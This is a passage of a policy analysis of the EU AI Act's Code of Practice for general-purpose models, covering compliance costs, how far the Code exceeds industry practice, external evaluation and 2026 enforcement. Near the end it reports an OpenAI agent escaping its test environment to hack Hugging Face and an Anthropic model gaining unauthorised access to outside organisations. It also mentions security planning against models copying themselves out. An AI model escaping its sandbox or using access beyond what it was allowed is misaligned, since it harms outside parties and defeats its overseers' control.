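The gap is also wider for some companies than for others. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a panel of eight experts gave none of the eight companies it graded better than a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were well ahead of the rest. The institute, where Uuk works, concluded that companies' practices did not yet meet the rigour, measurability or transparency the Code envisions. This makes "what many companies already do" sound optimistic, though it does not flatly contradict Uuk's article, which referred to "many companies" and to "progress".

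Supporters still had a political reason to stress the Code's overlap with industry practice. In the United States, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most ambitious ones did not. But a rule that requires only what companies already do can improve safety only by preventing them from doing less or by making other companies catch up. If CSET and Papadatos are right that the Code goes further, companies have new work to do, and supporters have to argue that the work is justified.

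### Estimates of the cost

In December 2023, before the Act was final and long before the Code, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* put the cost of compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. The organisation, which wanted stricter rules for these models, based the estimate on Article 28b of the European Parliament's version of the Act, the most demanding proposal then under negotiation.

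The highest percentage applies to models trained with 10^24 operations. At 10^25, the Act's eventual threshold for systemic risk, the estimate was 0.42% of investment, or roughly €1 million on €234 million. About half of that was for internal evaluation by five full-time staff over four months. The rest was for an external evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The estimate at least includes a figure for staff time, which Microsoft and Google had not given when they complained about it.

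The Future Society called these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and some of its choices lower the percentages. It counted the full price of chips and other hardware as investment in one model, although a company can reuse them for the next one. It also left out the cost of stronger security for model weights.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the final Code, which says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The figures still being cited are for AI systems, which have different duties under the Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), for example, repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of a system's cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which in 2024 expected a high-risk system to cost about $600,000 initially and $100,000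 a year after that.

The Future Society's estimate also depends on disputed claims about industry practice, because it counted only the costs the law would add. It assumed that companies already had teams looking for dangerous behaviour in their models and would keep them whatever the law required. If companies have since cut back their testing, as Hinton, Acemoglu and the others wrote, the law would add more work than the estimate includes.

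## How far does the Code go beyond what companies were doing?

Stelling and colleagues found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most measures in the third draft, but a count of quotes isn't enough to show that the Code adds nothing to what companies were already doing.

### What a matching quote leaves open

A quote may match only part of a measure. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table has entries on auditing for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone searching for relevant quotes would count both. But the entries mainly describe audits of the companies' security, while Measure 8.1 of the final Code concerns assurance to the board or a similar body that the company's whole process for managing systemic risk is adequate. Google DeepMind's framework mentions auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard.

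Companies also don't always follow the practices they publish. In 2023 several of them made voluntary commitments to the White House and set up addresses where outsiders could report vulnerabilities. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the mapping paper, said in a talk on the final Code that someone had tested these addresses and found that almost none of the companies fixed the problems (Campos 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). He was speaking from memory and did not name the test, so the scale of the failure is uncertain. Anyone searching public documents for precedents would still have counted each address as one.

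A company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. According to Campos, Anthropic removed insider threats from the definition of ASL-3, one of its security levels, ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said its view of the risk had changed, but Campos suspected that the company was also not ready to defend itself against its own staff. The final Code requires a signatory's security goal to cover insiders, so a signatory could exclude them only by withdrawing from the Code.

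The precedents may also come from different companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers compare 12 companies with 10 measures, and that exactly five companies match each measure. That gives 50 matches out of 120 possible, so the average company matches about 42% of the measures and still has almost six of the ten left to adopt.

The same 50 matches could come from very different industries. If five companies account for all of them, those five already match every measure and the other seven match none. If ten companies match four measures each and two match five, even the best company matches only half the measures. A reader needs a count for each company, as well as for each measure, to tell these cases apart.

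Campos thought companies had been "cherry picking" practices, so none was ahead of the others on everything. Some frameworks covered persuasion, for example, and others covered cyber attacks. That resembles an even spread of matches across companies. But three of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's table (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had no public safety framework at all, so some of the matches must be concentrated in the companies with one.

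### The changes Campos expected

Campos compared the final Code with existing practice, commitment by commitment. He saw little change in how companies decide which risks are acceptable, since the leading developers already had thresholds of some kind, but he welcomed the rule that thresholds must be measurable, which CSET had also singled out. He also thought the Code would close a loophole in Anthropic's policy, which allowed the company to use a temporary safeguard instead of stopping if a model crossed a threshold before the long-term safeguards were ready. This reading may be too strong, because Measure 4.2 lets a company add safeguards and assess the risk again. A temporary safeguard would therefore be enough if the company could justify calling the remaining risk acceptable.

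He expected a much larger change in risk estimation, because companies were not publishing any estimates. As an example of a useful estimate, he gave a 1 to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people.

The final text is less demanding than that. Under Measure 3.4, companies must estimate probability and severity with state-of-the-art methods, but they can give a qualitative score such as "moderate". Campos also believed that some companies already made numerical estimates and kept them private to avoid bad publicity. If he was right, the Code's main effect for those companies would be that the AI Office learns about their estimates.

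On security, the final text requires a company to plan for outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Campos doubted that companies would be ready by mid-2026, because defending against insiders means assuming that any employee may be working for an attacker. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one already available for download.

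Internal governance surprised Yang most. He described a system in which an executive answers for each risk, a committee oversees the work, and internal auditors check it. OpenAI's framework had much of this, but few others did. Measure 8.1 requires companies to allocate the responsibilities but gives them some freedom in how they do it. The Code presumes that a detailed arrangement of committees and officers is sufficient, but doesn't require it.

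Campos knew of little existing reporting of serious incidents apart from a voluntary scheme at the Frontier Model Forum. The final Code gives a company two days to file a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The company must also investigate the causes.

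Campos has some stake in this assessment. He founded SaferAI, which works on risk modelling and risk estimation, and he ended the talk by saying that outside research in both areas could contribute to the Code. Henry Papadatos, who gives a similar list of advances, also works at SaferAI, so his list is not independent support.

### External evaluation

Companies had some precedent for external evaluation, but the Code goes well beyond it. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft compared that draft's rules on access for outside evaluators with "still-evolving norms". Microsoft thus conceded that a practice existed, but its claim is hard to test because norms that are still evolving have no settled level for a draft to exceed.

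Two months later Microsoft asked for external assessment to be optional. It argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that Recital 114 of the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that few people can assess systemic risks in models, and that nobody yet has well-founded criteria for judging whether external tests are valid. It wanted the Code merely to encourage assessment before release, and only if all of these conditions held:

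- the model posed more risk than existing models with systemic risk;
- the company lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself;
- the company could find qualified assessors.

The condition about expertise would have excused the developers with the strongest safety teams, and those developers probably also build many of the most capable models. Outsiders would have served only to make up for missing skill, but even a skilled company may have an interest in a favourable result.

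The final text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, still requires external evaluation, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which roughly means that it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The second is for a company that searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. That company must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

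These exceptions overlap with two of Microsoft's conditions, though the third draft had already excused sufficiently safe models. The drafters did not adopt the condition about in-house expertise.

A model card that mentions testing by an outside group would count as a precedent for this measure, but it may show little of what the measure requires. Evaluators must be financially independent of the company and have adequate time and access. The text suggests at least 20 business days in most cases, and access may include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. Its report to the AI Office must include any available reports from the evaluators, who keep control over publication.

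The duties continue after release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model and publish the criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days.

Campos hoped these rules would help evaluators, who have had little bargaining power because a company can stop working with anyone it finds too critical. The rules probably will help somewhat, but the company still chooses who tests its model before release and only has to explain the choice.

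### From the third draft to the final Code

The European Commission presented the third draft with 16 safety and security commitments, and the final Code has ten. Part of the reduction comes from merging commitments that overlapped, as Microsoft had asked. The drafters also changed some of the content:

| Subject | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection at least to RAND's SL3 level | A description of the attackers to plan for, with no required RAND level |
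| Early reporting | Capability forecasts, expected risks and plans due four weeks after the first notification | Only the company's framework has to be final by then; the report on the model is due by release |
| Near-misses | Companies record and report them | Companies report them if they are connected to a serious incident, and treat them as a possible reason to reassess a model |
| Languages | Tests of multilingual models in all major European languages | No specific rule |
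| Workers who report risks | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is one of several examples of a healthy risk culture |

Most of these changes made the Code less demanding or more flexible, so a company document that fell short of a measure in March may have been closer to meeting it in July. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, and companies must still update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe.

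Campos called the loss of the whistleblower commitment one of the Code's biggest failures. He suspected that a large company had pushed for its removal, but said he was not sure. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting seem to have seen a gap too, because in their statement on the final text they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblower channel. The office has since launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

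The law firm Freshfields notes that the drafters also replaced the term "piracy domains" in the copyright chapter with a narrower description, which covers websites known for persistent, commercial infringement at the time a company's crawler visits them.

### Practice after July 2025

The final Code's glossary distinguishes "best practice", the methods that providers of these models accept as best, from the "state of the art", which goes beyond it. Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation must be at least state of the art. For these tasks, a company must therefore do more than match its competitors, even if they all do the same thing.

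Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide what is state of the art. In April 2026, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues argued in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that academics, civil society and independent experts should have a say, and that companies' practice alone should not decide it. They proposed that a method qualify if it is technically feasible, strikes a good balance between effectiveness and burden, and is open to independent checking. The Future Society's summary of the memo, published under the same title (2026), recommends that the AI Office keep a register of methods that currently qualify.

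This is a proposal, and some of its authors had worked on the Code or campaigned for it. If the AI Office adopts it, a company could meet every measure one year and fall short the next without changing its practices. Keeping up with the forefront of research would not guarantee safety, since evidence that risk management practices work in the real world is still limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

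The Future of Life Institute's table shows roughly how far companies were from the Code's governance measures four months after the Code was published. OpenAI had a board committee that could reverse decisions about releasing a model. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework, and no mention of audits in xAI's or Meta's. xAI had signed the safety chapter, yet it wrote in its framework that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh risks found by a benchmark. That is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which allows a company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

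The table can't show that xAI broke its commitments, because a company may have internal procedures that its public framework leaves out. It also makes the Code look stricter than it is in places. It presents appointing a head of audit or a similar officer as a duty, although this is part of the optional arrangement in Measure 8.1.

### Enforcement in 2026

In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she described the subjects as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models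 are used. Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. That does not show whether they met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

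Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission could learn little of this from a collection of published quotes.

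On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. The Act's exemption for research may complicate an investigation, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have doubted that the Act extends that far.

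The Code covers development before release, and its security measures include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. If the legal experts are right, CCIA's complaint that duties during development go beyond the Act had some merit.

Campos had guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026. The requests show what the AI Office wants to know, but not yet how close companies have come to that figure. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and others warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Without these checks, the AI Office has to trust much of what a signatory reports, as readers of a safety framework already do.
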